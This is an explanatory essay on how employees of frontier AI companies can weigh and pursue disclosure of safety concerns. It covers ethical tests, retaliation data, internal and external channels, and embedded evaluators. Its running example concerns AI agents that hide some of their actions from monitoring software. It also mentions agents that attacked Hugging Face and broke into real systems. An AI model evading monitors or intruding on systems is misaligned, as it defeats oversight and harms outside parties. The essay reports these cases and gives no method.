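Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to prove whether the researchers leaked information. Other records may survive, such as Slack messages, the authorisation Balesni describes and Wang's requests to the IT department. If the researchers publicly consented to the release of their personnel files, OpenAI would have less reason to cite their privacy, though it could still protect trade secrets and the names of colleagues.

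## Deciding whether to disclose

An insider with a concern has less time to decide than outsiders, who can wait for more evidence before they judge OpenAI's dismissals. She has to guess how her company will treat her and, before a model has harmed anyone, how dangerous it is.

An insider needs to work out how serious and likely the harm is, how good her evidence is, who could act on it, what confidential information the disclosure would reveal, what legal protection she has and what she could lose. The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. If she decides that the harm is minor, for example, she doesn't need to calculate what her shares are worth.

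Suppose a safety researcher works on the software that monitors her company's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. She discovers that an agent can hide some of its actions from the software. Her managers listen, judge the risk small and go ahead with a plan to give the agents more access to the company's systems. She thinks they are wrong, but as far as she knows they have broken no law.

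### The questions in order

The researcher should estimate the gravity and the likelihood of the harm separately, and she should do so for the specific problem she might disclose rather than for AI in general. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but stressed that current models present a relatively low risk, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). She could agree with both statements and still not know whether her company's monitoring gap matters. She needs to estimate the extra risk from that gap, which might be a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious accident over the next year.

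To judge her evidence, she can separate what she saw from what colleagues told her and what she infers. If she has watched agents evade the monitor ten times in tests, she has strong evidence that the gap exists, but weaker evidence that an agent would exploit it in ordinary use, which is the claim her managers reject. She can also write down how a competent colleague who disagreed would explain the results, and what finding would change her mind.

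To work out who could act, AIWI suggests that insiders ask how likely it is that senior management doesn't know about the problem. If managers don't know, telling them is probably the quickest way to get it fixed. The researcher's managers already know, so reporting to them again will achieve little, and she needs someone who can overrule or influence them. The board could overrule them. A regulator may have no power over a lawful risk. A journalist can't order the company to do anything but may reach customers and legislators who can put pressure on it.

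Disclosure can also cause harm. A public account of how agents evade the monitor would help anyone trying to misuse the agents, and because developers train models on text from the internet, later models might learn the method too. She could say how large the gap is without explaining how it works, but her warning would then be less convincing.

She may also give away her identity. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reports that anonymous insiders revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and identify which employees had access to the information. Few people will have tested the researcher's monitor, so the content of a warning alone could identify her.

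Her legal protection depends on whom she tells. She is probably a covered employee under SB 53, which would protect her if she warned California's attorney general about a danger that met the law's threshold. US law is unlikely to protect her if she goes to a journalist. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern, even inside the company.

It makes sense for insiders to consider the personal consequences of disclosure last, because these can bias their answers to the earlier questions. A researcher has a motive to judge her evidence weak if she has $2 million in unvested stock, or strong if she has just lost a promotion.

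### When disclosure is permitted, and when it is a duty

The best-known ethical test comes from the American philosopher Richard De George, who set it out in his textbook *Business Ethics*. He had worked on the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. De George assumes that going public damages the company and the people in it, so an employee needs a strong reason. He holds that it is morally permitted if three conditions are met:

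1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern known.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the internal procedures, usually up to the board.

Disclosure becomes a duty only if two further conditions hold:

4. She has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
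5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

These conditions are easier to apply to a fuel tank than to a frontier model. The phrase "will do serious harm", read literally, excludes almost every AI risk, because nobody can be certain that the harm will happen. If any small chance of catastrophe counts, the condition covers every major release, since the leaders of several developers have themselves warned of catastrophe. Under a workable reading, the insider considers the size of the harm together with its probability, which requires an estimate.

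The third condition assumes that internal procedures end. A company can acknowledge a concern quickly, send updates and still set no date for a final decision, so an employee could follow the procedure indefinitely without exhausting it. A fairer test would treat a procedure as exhausted once it can no longer affect the decision. The researcher has not reached that point, because she has spoken only to her managers.

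De George's conditions for a duty to disclose are even harder to meet. Impartial experts may disagree about the risk, and the most persuasive documents may be trade secrets. The chance that one employee will change a large company's plans is usually small. His test will therefore often permit an AI insider to reveal a danger that breaks no law, but rarely oblige her to.

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this test fits actual whistleblowers badly. They usually suffer badly for it, they seldom prevent the harm, and many of them expose wrongs that involve no physical danger. Davis gives the example of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, Boisjoly testified about the decision to launch it. His testimony could not save the crew, yet most people would call him a whistleblower and think he was right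 to testify.

Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. On his account, a person must reveal what she learned through her work for a legitimate organisation that she joined voluntarily, if she believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

This test handles uncertainty better, because a reckless gamble with other people's safety can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt. It doesn't require documents or a good chance of success. But the insider has to decide whether her company is doing wrong or just making a mistake. If the researcher's managers looked at her results honestly and judged the risk acceptable, they may be mistaken without doing wrong. The case for wrongdoing is much stronger if they hid the results from the board. The test also requires her beliefs to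 be true, which gives her little guidance in advance because she can only check whether they are justified.

Davis's condition about contribution helps distinguish among AI staff. The researcher builds the monitor that allows her managers to call the agents safe, so her work contributes directly to any wrong. An employee who sells office software for the same company bears much less responsibility. Resigning may not end the researcher's contribution, because the company will go on using what she built.

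In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola treat whistleblowing as an ordinary practice within organisations rather than a last resort for exceptional people. On their view, people in an organisation owe each other an account of how they use the powers that come with their roles, so reporting a misuse of power is part of the job. The organisation owes its staff a safe way to report. This view applies most clearly to abuses, such as a manager suppressing a test result. It offers less guidance to an employee whose company is openly and lawfully taking a risk that she thinks too high.

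De George's test and Ceva and Bocchiola's account both favour the researcher sending a written report to someone above her managers before she goes outside the company. The order of steps matters less in Davis's account. Reporting internally first is hard advice to follow because it carries risks.

### What disclosure costs

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all 216 reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought fewer than one in five of them to light. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. The group is small and the figure rests on their own allegations, but these people exposed serious wrongdoing at large companies, so their experience is relevant to someone thinking of going public.

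Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but 14% in industries without such rewards. They conclude that access to information and monetary rewards both matter, while reputational incentives seem weak except for journalists in large cases. AI insiders have the information but usually can't expect a reward, because lawful conduct, even if dangerous, brings no fines to share.

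The Global Business Ethics Survey, which the US-based Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) runs among ordinary employees, gives a lower figure for a much wider population. In the 2023 edition, 46% of respondents worldwide who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation, the same share as in 2020, according to Jaeger. They had reported workplace misconduct in general, and few of them would have attracted any publicity.

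ECI's surveys measure retaliation "perceived by employees" (*Global Business Ethics Survey*, 2021). Some respondents may blame a bad review on their report when it had another cause, and others may never learn that their report was why they missed a promotion. The results also vary widely between surveys. In the United States, the share who perceived retaliation was 44% in ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), twice the 22% recorded in 2013. None of these figures gives an individual's own probability of retaliation, but together they suggest that it is common enough to plan for.

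In a US study published in 1999, the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe found that 69% of the whistleblowers they surveyed had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 64% said that employers in their field had blacklisted them. Retaliation was most severe when the misconduct was systematic and part of how the organisation made its money. The researcher's complaint would delay a product, so it may provoke more retaliation than a complaint about a colleague's expenses.

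Blacklisting could be especially damaging in AI because so few companies build frontier models. A researcher who loses the trust of two or three of them may have to leave the work she trained for. Safety nonprofits and universities may welcome her, but they pay far less. AIWI describes the case of Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla after an incident he had helped to prevent. The company put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he remains unemployed.

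*Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (2019), by Peter van der Velden and colleagues, reports on 27 Dutch whistleblowers. About 85% had severe or very severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression, distrust or sleeping problems, and about half had symptoms at clinical levels. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, and people who had suffered most may have been more willing to take part. The findings are still a good reason to arrange support before disclosing, including someone to talk to who works outside the industry.

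Equity adds a financial risk that most people in these studies did not face. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, put most of his family's wealth at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for frontier AI staff. In 2026 AIWI invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, about the concerns they might raise and what stops them. It has promised a report, but no results appear to be public. The respondents will be volunteers, who may be more worried than their colleagues. AIWI also has to confirm that they work at these companies, and plans to do so partly by asking questions that only an insider could answer.

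Some AI workers are keeping quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they fear damage to their reputations, according to a study described in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). This fear affects the decision to disclose at its first step, before any question of law or equity arises.

### Is it safer to report internally first?

According to AIWI, three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first reported internally, but so had the people in 95% of retaliation cases.

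It is tempting to combine the two figures. If 75% of whistleblowers report internally and make up 95% of the people who suffer retaliation, they are overrepresented among the victims by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27. The 25% who go straight outside make up only 5% of the victims, a factor of 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.2. Dividing one factor by the other gives the relative risk:

(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

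By this calculation, someone who reports internally first is about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as someone who goes straight to the authorities. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is unreliable because the two percentages describe different groups of people.

The 75% figure covers people who won awards, which the SEC pays only when a tip leads to successful enforcement with penalties above $1 million. It leaves out people who told only their employer, such as those in the retaliation cases who lost their jobs and never contacted the SEC. The figure therefore probably understates the share of whistleblowers who report internally first.

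A small change in that share has a large effect on the result. If 90% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, the relative risk would fall from 6.3 to 2.1. At 95% it would be 1, meaning that internal reporting carried no extra risk, and at 97% it would be about 0.6, so internal reporting would look safer. Nobody knows the true share for AI companies.

The source of the 95% figure is also unclear. In December 2025, AIWI attributed the figure to retaliation cases documented by the SEC. A month later, its assessment of OpenAI's policy cited research by Kohn and others that put the share at over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, a much broader category.

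Part of the gap is probably real, though, because employers often don't know who went outside and so can't punish them. The SEC keeps the names of its sources confidential, and a person can report anonymously through a lawyer. This protection comes from secrecy rather than from going outside, so a truly anonymous internal channel may also provide it, and someone who criticises her employer in public under her own name loses it.

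There are still good arguments for reporting internally first. The company may fix the problem within days, which no regulator could do. Anyone she tells later will want to know whether she did, and under New York law a worker is normally expected to notify her employer before going to a public body. A recorded internal report also makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know.

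But an internal report also alerts the company, which can then watch the reporter more closely, cut her access to the evidence or start collecting reasons to dismiss her. If her concern is about securities, Dodd-Frank doesn't protect her until she also reports to the SEC. The National Whistleblower Center's advice to avoid internal channels makes most sense for securities fraud by executives, because the people receiving the report may be the ones committing the fraud, and the SEC can act and may pay an award.

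Going outside the company first makes less sense for a technical danger that breaks no law. There may be no outside authority with the power to act, and the people best able to fix the problem work at the company. Insiders at AI companies should therefore usually start inside if managers may not know about the danger and being identified is unlikely to lead to retaliation. They have much less reason to start inside if executives already know and have made their decision, or if the concern is that executives are hiding something. In either case, insiders should see a lawyer first.

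### What going public has brought

AIWI has documented six cases in which a named person raised concerns at an AI or technology company, and 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. Some change at the company followed in all six named cases.

Jack Poulson spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, before he resigned. His campaign helped end the project. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. Google removed Timnit Gebru after executives blocked her research on AI risks. Her removal led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures and contributed to changes in how Google organised its AI ethics work.

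The personal results varied. Three of the six founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company in question. At least half had legal support.

An insider can't use these cases to estimate how likely she is to succeed. AIWI published 22 of the more than 70 cases it reviewed, and warnings that achieved nothing are less likely to be widely known. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies for their side. It says it doesn't know how directly Kokotajlo's case led to the laws that followed. Most of the six concerns were about harms people could already see, such as Facebook's effects on its users or images that anyone could generate. It is harder to make a case about a danger that has not yet appeared.

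The 16 anonymous cases are closer to the work of frontier developers. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, and a sample of the 16 runs from March 2025 to February 2026. In April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. After journalists published an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Because that story was based on a document, officials could respond without having to trust whoever had leaked it.

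### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read disclosure by an AI insider was a series of posts on X that contained no documents. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

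Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure would make it do. He was warning about where the whole industry was heading rather than reporting a particular act.

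By De George's test, Coxon was far from having a duty to go public, since he had no documented evidence of a specific danger. But his announcement consisted mainly of opinions, which need much less justification than leaked secrets. Davis's account fits him better. He had spent three years helping to build systems he had come to think reckless, and by speaking he stopped taking part in the silence about them.

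His message was already familiar to colleagues. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Six people at the leading companies said that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Within days, several researchers still working at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own worries.

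On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon supported him. Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

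It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei's essay doesn't name him (Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026), and it gives two other reasons for Amodei's change of mind: the speed of progress since the summer, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei may also have started the 3,800-word essay before Coxon resigned. Most plausibly, the incidents had already shifted the views of executives and staff, and Coxon made it easier for them to speak and added pressure to do so soon.

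Politicians also responded quickly. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, both took up his warning, and *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that it had brought three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same legislation. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. No major federal proposal on frontier AI had become law by early December.

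On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system, and he called for a slowdown. The council was considering several AI bills, including one from its speaker, Julie Menin, that would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines recovered, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Dyck and colleagues' findings suggest that such rewards would lead to more reports, though only about breaches of law.

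Coxon lost some privacy because of the publicity. At Stanford University in November, he called his OpenAI stake "blood money" but indicated that he was keeping it, and people ridiculed him online. A few days later he promised to donate its full value to AI safety organisations. The media attention had taken a toll on him, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), though he said he felt fine. By then Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Coxon was accusing it of planning to start, as early as 2027, the kind of self-improvement he had warned about.

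Another insider can't count on the attention Coxon received. Before Coxon, Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had left AI companies and voiced concerns without a comparable response in Congress. Coxon spoke weeks after two companies had admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems, while both were preparing to go public. The next resignation will be less novel and may come at a quieter time.

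His case also suggests that publishing an opinion can be safer than sharing information. Hubinger and others who publicly agreed with Coxon kept their jobs in the days that followed, while OpenAI dismissed three researchers a few weeks later over how they had handled sensitive information. The companies differ and the facts are disputed, so the comparison supports only a modest conclusion, but it matches what one would expect from contracts and statutes.

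### An example with numbers

The researcher with the faulty monitor can put rough numbers on her choice. Suppose the board has now also heard her concern and declined to act. She could describe the problem publicly under her own name, without detailing how agents evade the monitor, or stay and keep arguing. All figures below are invented.

If the company dismisses her, she expects to lose $1.5 million in unvested stock and $400,000 in pay while she looks for work. She puts the chance of dismissal at 60%, so her expected cost is 0.6 × $1.9 million, or $1.14 million.

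She thinks there is a 1% chance that the gap will lead to an accident costing other people $5 billion, and that fixing the monitor would halve that chance. The fix is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $25 million. She estimates speaking publicly would raise the chance of a fix by five percentage points compared with staying. The expected benefit is 0.05 × $25 million, or $1.25 million, slightly more than her cost.

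The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25m | $1.14m | Disclosure, narrowly |
| Equity at risk is $3m | $1.25m | $2.04m | Staying |
| Chance of dismissal is 30% | $1.25m | $0.57m | Disclosure |
| Chance of dismissal is 90% | $1.25m | $1.71m | Staying |
| Disclosure raises the chance of a fix by 1 point | $0.25m | $1.14m | Staying |
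| Disclosure raises the chance of a fix by 20 points | $5m | $1.14m | Disclosure |
| Chance of an accident is 0.1% | $0.125m | $1.14m | Staying |
| Chance of an accident is 5% | $6.25m | $1.14m | Disclosure |
| She publishes details that create a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5bn attack | $1.25m | $1.64m | Staying |

The starting numbers are so close that a change in any of these inputs can reverse the choice, so it matters how far off each one could be. She can look up her equity, and the chance of dismissal can't exceed 100%, which would bring her cost to $1.9 million. But she could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of an accident or the effect of speaking out. If disclosure raised the chance of a fix by ten points, it would be worth $2.5 million, more than her cost even if dismissal were certain. With an increase of only one point, it wouldn't be worth doing even at a 30%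 risk of dismissal.

She should therefore spend most of her effort on those two estimates, although her own finances are easier to think about and more frightening. She can ask who would have to change their mind, what they have done after earlier warnings and whether her evidence contains anything they don't already know. Comparing disclosure with staying matters just as much. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a coalition of concerned AI staff after Coxon's resignation, she encouraged remaining staff to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". If the researcher has a 4% chance of winning the argument from inside and would lose that chance by leaving, a disclosure with a 5% chance of success adds only one percentage point.

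One weakness of the calculation is that it gives a dollar lost by the researcher the same weight as a dollar lost by a stranger, which most moral views don't require. If she gives her own losses double weight, the cost rises to $2.28 million and the calculation favours staying. De George's fifth condition gives her some room to do this, since it makes disclosure a duty only if the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

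The calculation also becomes unreliable when the possible harm is enormous. If she replaced the $5 billion accident with human extinction, even a tiny probability would outweigh any salary, and by the same reasoning every worried employee should go public about everything. The answer would depend entirely on a probability that nobody can check. She can guard against this by counting only the extra risk from this particular decision, and by asking a knowledgeable person who doesn't share her fears to estimate it too.

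The method of disclosure can matter more than any of these refinements. Suppose she could instead confidentially warn someone with influence over the company. This would raise the chance of a fix by only two points, with a 10% chance that her employer finds out and dismisses her. The expected benefit falls to $500,000 and the cost to $190,000. That leaves a net benefit of $310,000, compared with $110,000 for going public, even though the confidential warning is less than half as likely to work.

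## Ways to act without going public

In the numerical example, a confidential warning was better than a public one because it put much less at risk. An insider has about a dozen ways to act without going public, and the order in which she uses them matters. For instance, talking to her manager can ruin her chance of reporting anonymously a week later.

### Before telling anyone

The safest person for an insider to tell first is a lawyer who represents her, not the company. The lawyer can work out which laws cover the concern, help her record the problem in ways the law protects, and prepare her for retaliation. She should make contact from a personal phone she doesn't use for work. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants offer AI whistleblowers financial support.

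She should also keep dated notes of what she saw, who was present, what a manager replied, and the titles and locations of the documents that would prove it. Investigators find notes from the time more persuasive than memories from six months later. She should leave out test results and technical details, since a private notebook full of confidential data may breach her NDA. Deleting things is risky too. OpenAI treats losing records that staff must keep for a legal case as misconduct, and she can't use messages that have disappeared to clear herself later, as the Signal chats in the October dismissals showed.

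Taking company documents as insurance is usually a mistake, though many insiders want to do it. OpenAI, for one, lists such copying as theft unless the law protects it. Company systems often log downloads, so the company may learn about the copying before it hears the concern, and then have a reason to dismiss the insider that is unrelated to safety.

Copying confidential documents can reduce what a worker recovers in court, even in a good case. Christine McKennon, who worked for a Nashville newspaper publisher, copied confidential financial papers because she feared for her job, and later sued for age discrimination. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court let her claim proceed. But it held that an employer who discovers such misconduct after a dismissal generally doesn't have to take the worker back, and owes lost pay only up to the date it found out.

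An insider can instead leave the file where it is and write down its title, date and folder. An authority with the power to demand documents can then ask for it by name. The company could delete the file first, but it would run a serious legal risk if it expected an investigation.

### Inside the company

**Colleagues and managers.** Talking to a colleague or manager is the quickest route and may resolve the concern. An insider may learn that another team already ran a test she thought was missing, or her manager may order it that day. OpenAI requires managers to pass concerns on promptly. But she leaves no record and gives up her anonymity. If the same concern reaches the hotline a few days later, her manager will know who sent it. Anyone who might want to report anonymously should decide whether to do so before discussing the concern with anyone at work.

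An insider can put her objection in a memo to the person who will make the decision, which is harder to forget than a conversation. One page is enough to state what the company is about to do, what she has seen, what finding would change her mind and when she needs a reply. It helps to address the company's own standard for judging decisions. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people behind it meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". By that standard, a memo showing that the people who approved a launch never saw a particular result has a better chance of succeeding than one that calls the launch reckless.

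Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had spent the summer on this route. He argued in a Slack channel for keeping models' reasoning readable. The channel had about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the Hindustan Times. Pachocki later said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody can monitor. Two days later, as Koch and his co-authors point out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is less visible. A worker who takes this route should expect some agreement like Pachocki's, and should also ask for a change to a specific decision.

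A report to the company's hotline, its formal channel, goes to people whose job is to handle it, and at OpenAI and Anthropic reporters can answer questions anonymously. But OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report, and the details that make a report usable can also identify its author. She has to keep logging in, because one unanswered question can end the case. OpenAI's ban on retaliation also covers people who help a colleague raise a concern or take part in an investigation. Reporting this way leaves most other options open, but the reporter can no longer surprise the company, which now knows that someone is worried.

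**The safety committee or the board.** Directors can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI staff have no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but some outsiders do. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that began assessing OpenAI's safety tests in December, may take disputes about its access directly to the committee, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Employees can still write to a director, and Balesni spoke to one, but they have no guarantee of an answer.

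Boards often do little with such letters. Shane Jones took his warnings about Microsoft's image generator to the board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. According to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. Directors meet a few times a year and get most of their information from executives. A letter is more likely to lead to action if it asks for something directors can order at one meeting, such as an outside review.

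Employees can sign a **joint letter**, since a company can dismiss one critic more easily than hundreds. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. He returned within days. The OpenAI letter wasn't about safety, but it shows how much power staff have when nearly all of them act together. Such wins may not last. By 2026 Sofia Liguori was resigning over Google's military work.

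A letter with five signatures offers almost none of this protection and gives managers a list of critics. Drafting by committee also tends to weaken the demand. A letter that circulates among hundreds of people will probably leak, so signing makes sense only for people who could accept seeing it in a newspaper.

An employee can refuse the work or ask for a transfer. California's section 1102.5 protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break the law, and OpenAI promises not to punish anyone for refusing to take part in misconduct. Neither protects someone who refuses lawful work that she thinks is dangerous, and an at-will employer can dismiss her for it. Refusing puts pressure on the company if few people can do the job, because finding a replacement takes time. A transfer is safer and ends her direct part in the project, but she can no longer see the evidence,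 and the work continues with one fewer sceptic.

### Putting a question to an expert

AIWI's Third Opinion service is for someone who doesn't yet know whether she has a concern worth reporting. She asks a question anonymously on a secure platform, leaving out anything confidential. She and AIWI then agree on independent experts to answer it, and her employer is not informed.

The question needs to be specific enough to get a useful answer without revealing company secrets. The researcher whose monitor misses some actions by her company's agents could ask how serious it would be if a monitoring tool failed to record one in fifty actions by an agent with access to internal systems, provided that she invented the number. If she describes her company's actual tool and how the agents get around it, she is disclosing a secret to a private third party, whatever platform she uses. If she asks only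 whether monitoring matters, she learns nothing. The expert also can't tell her what her managers know, so the reply can strengthen a memo but can't replace one.

### Support groups

Psst.org, a nonprofit for whistleblowers in the technology industry, runs an encrypted online "safe" where workers can leave accounts of what they have seen. If several people deposit similar accounts, Psst's lawyers can combine them so that nobody has to vouch for the whole story alone. The Signals Network, another nonprofit, arranges legal help, psychological support and sometimes a safe place to stay for the whistleblowers it takes on.

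Whistleblower support groups can shorten the search for a lawyer and reduce the isolation that harms many whistleblowers. They can't make a company change course, and they rarely publish what happened in a case, so outsiders can't measure how effective they are. They are also private third parties, and although a conversation with a group's lawyer about legal advice is normally privileged, a chat with its press officer isn't. An insider should ask whether a conversation is privileged before she describes anything confidential.

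### Confidential reports to an authority

Staff can report to **California's attorney general** through the office's whistleblower hotline. In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Nothing public connects the suit to a report from staff, but it shows that the office will take on a frontier developer. Anyone who knows about those incidents can now report to an office that is already looking for evidence. The suit came about four months after the attack, so a report to the attorney general is more likely to bring a penalty than to stop a release. SB 53 requires the office to publish anonymised totals of covered employees' reports every year from 2027, which will give the first sign of how many people use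 this route.

An insider can send the **SEC** a tip anonymously through a lawyer, and an award runs from 10% to 30% of what the commission collects in a successful case. The tip must involve securities law, so a dangerous model doesn't qualify by itself. A false statement to investors about safety testing might, and Anthropic's move to the stock market gives its staff more statements to investors to check. The commission works slowly and in private, as it did with the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts.

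**The EU AI Office** has an online tool that lets workers anonymously send documents in any official EU language and exchange messages through a secure inbox. The Office oversees companies' duties on systemic risk, so it can ask a developer about a likely breach before a release. No enforcement case has been publicly linked to the tool. Workers' legal protection depends on European employment law, so an engineer on a Californian contract can use the tool, but the EU Whistleblower Directive may not protect them.

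**Members of Congress.** A legislator's staff can meet an insider privately, write to the company and raise the matter at a hearing. OpenAI's policy protects reports to Congress, but SB 53 may not. This route carries the most risk of exposure of the four because a politician gains from publicity that may not help the worker. Legislators in the minority can't force the company to answer. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI refused to answer members of Congress who asked about incidents beyond Hugging Face. The insider should agree with the staff in advance on what they may repeat and whether they may mention having an inside source.

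An insider who reports confidentially to any of the four can still formally use the internal routes. But if an official's letter to the company quotes a detail that only a few people knew, using those routes becomes dangerous for everyone who knew it.

### Talking to embedded evaluators

Since October 2026, some staff have also been able to talk to outside evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so independent people should see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

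Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly.

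For staff, the most important term is Anthropic's instruction to share information with METR, except in the excluded categories, which the Hindustan Times reported. An employee who tells METR that a test looked wrong is therefore doing what her employer asked. The instruction gives her the company's permission but no legal protection, and a later management could withdraw it. It also doesn't cover the excluded categories, so an engineer worried about a model's architecture, as the OpenAI researchers were, can't take the details to METR. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The terms CNA reported include no such promise, so staff shouldn't assume that a conversation on company hardware is private.

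METR's first large report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what may happen to the information. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A worker's information can therefore shape a public conclusion without becoming public itself, which protects her identity but leaves readers with little to check.

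Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An employee with doubts about a bioweapons test would do better to raise them with METR, even though SecureBio knows the subject best.

Evaluators can also find a problem without anyone reporting it. In a three-week exercise whose results METR published in October 2026, one METR staff member and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The researcher with the faulty monitor could suggest to her manager that evaluators test it as a routine check, which is easier to agree to than an accusation.

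OpenAI's arrangement gives staff much less. The four evaluators it signed up in November are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company and have the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

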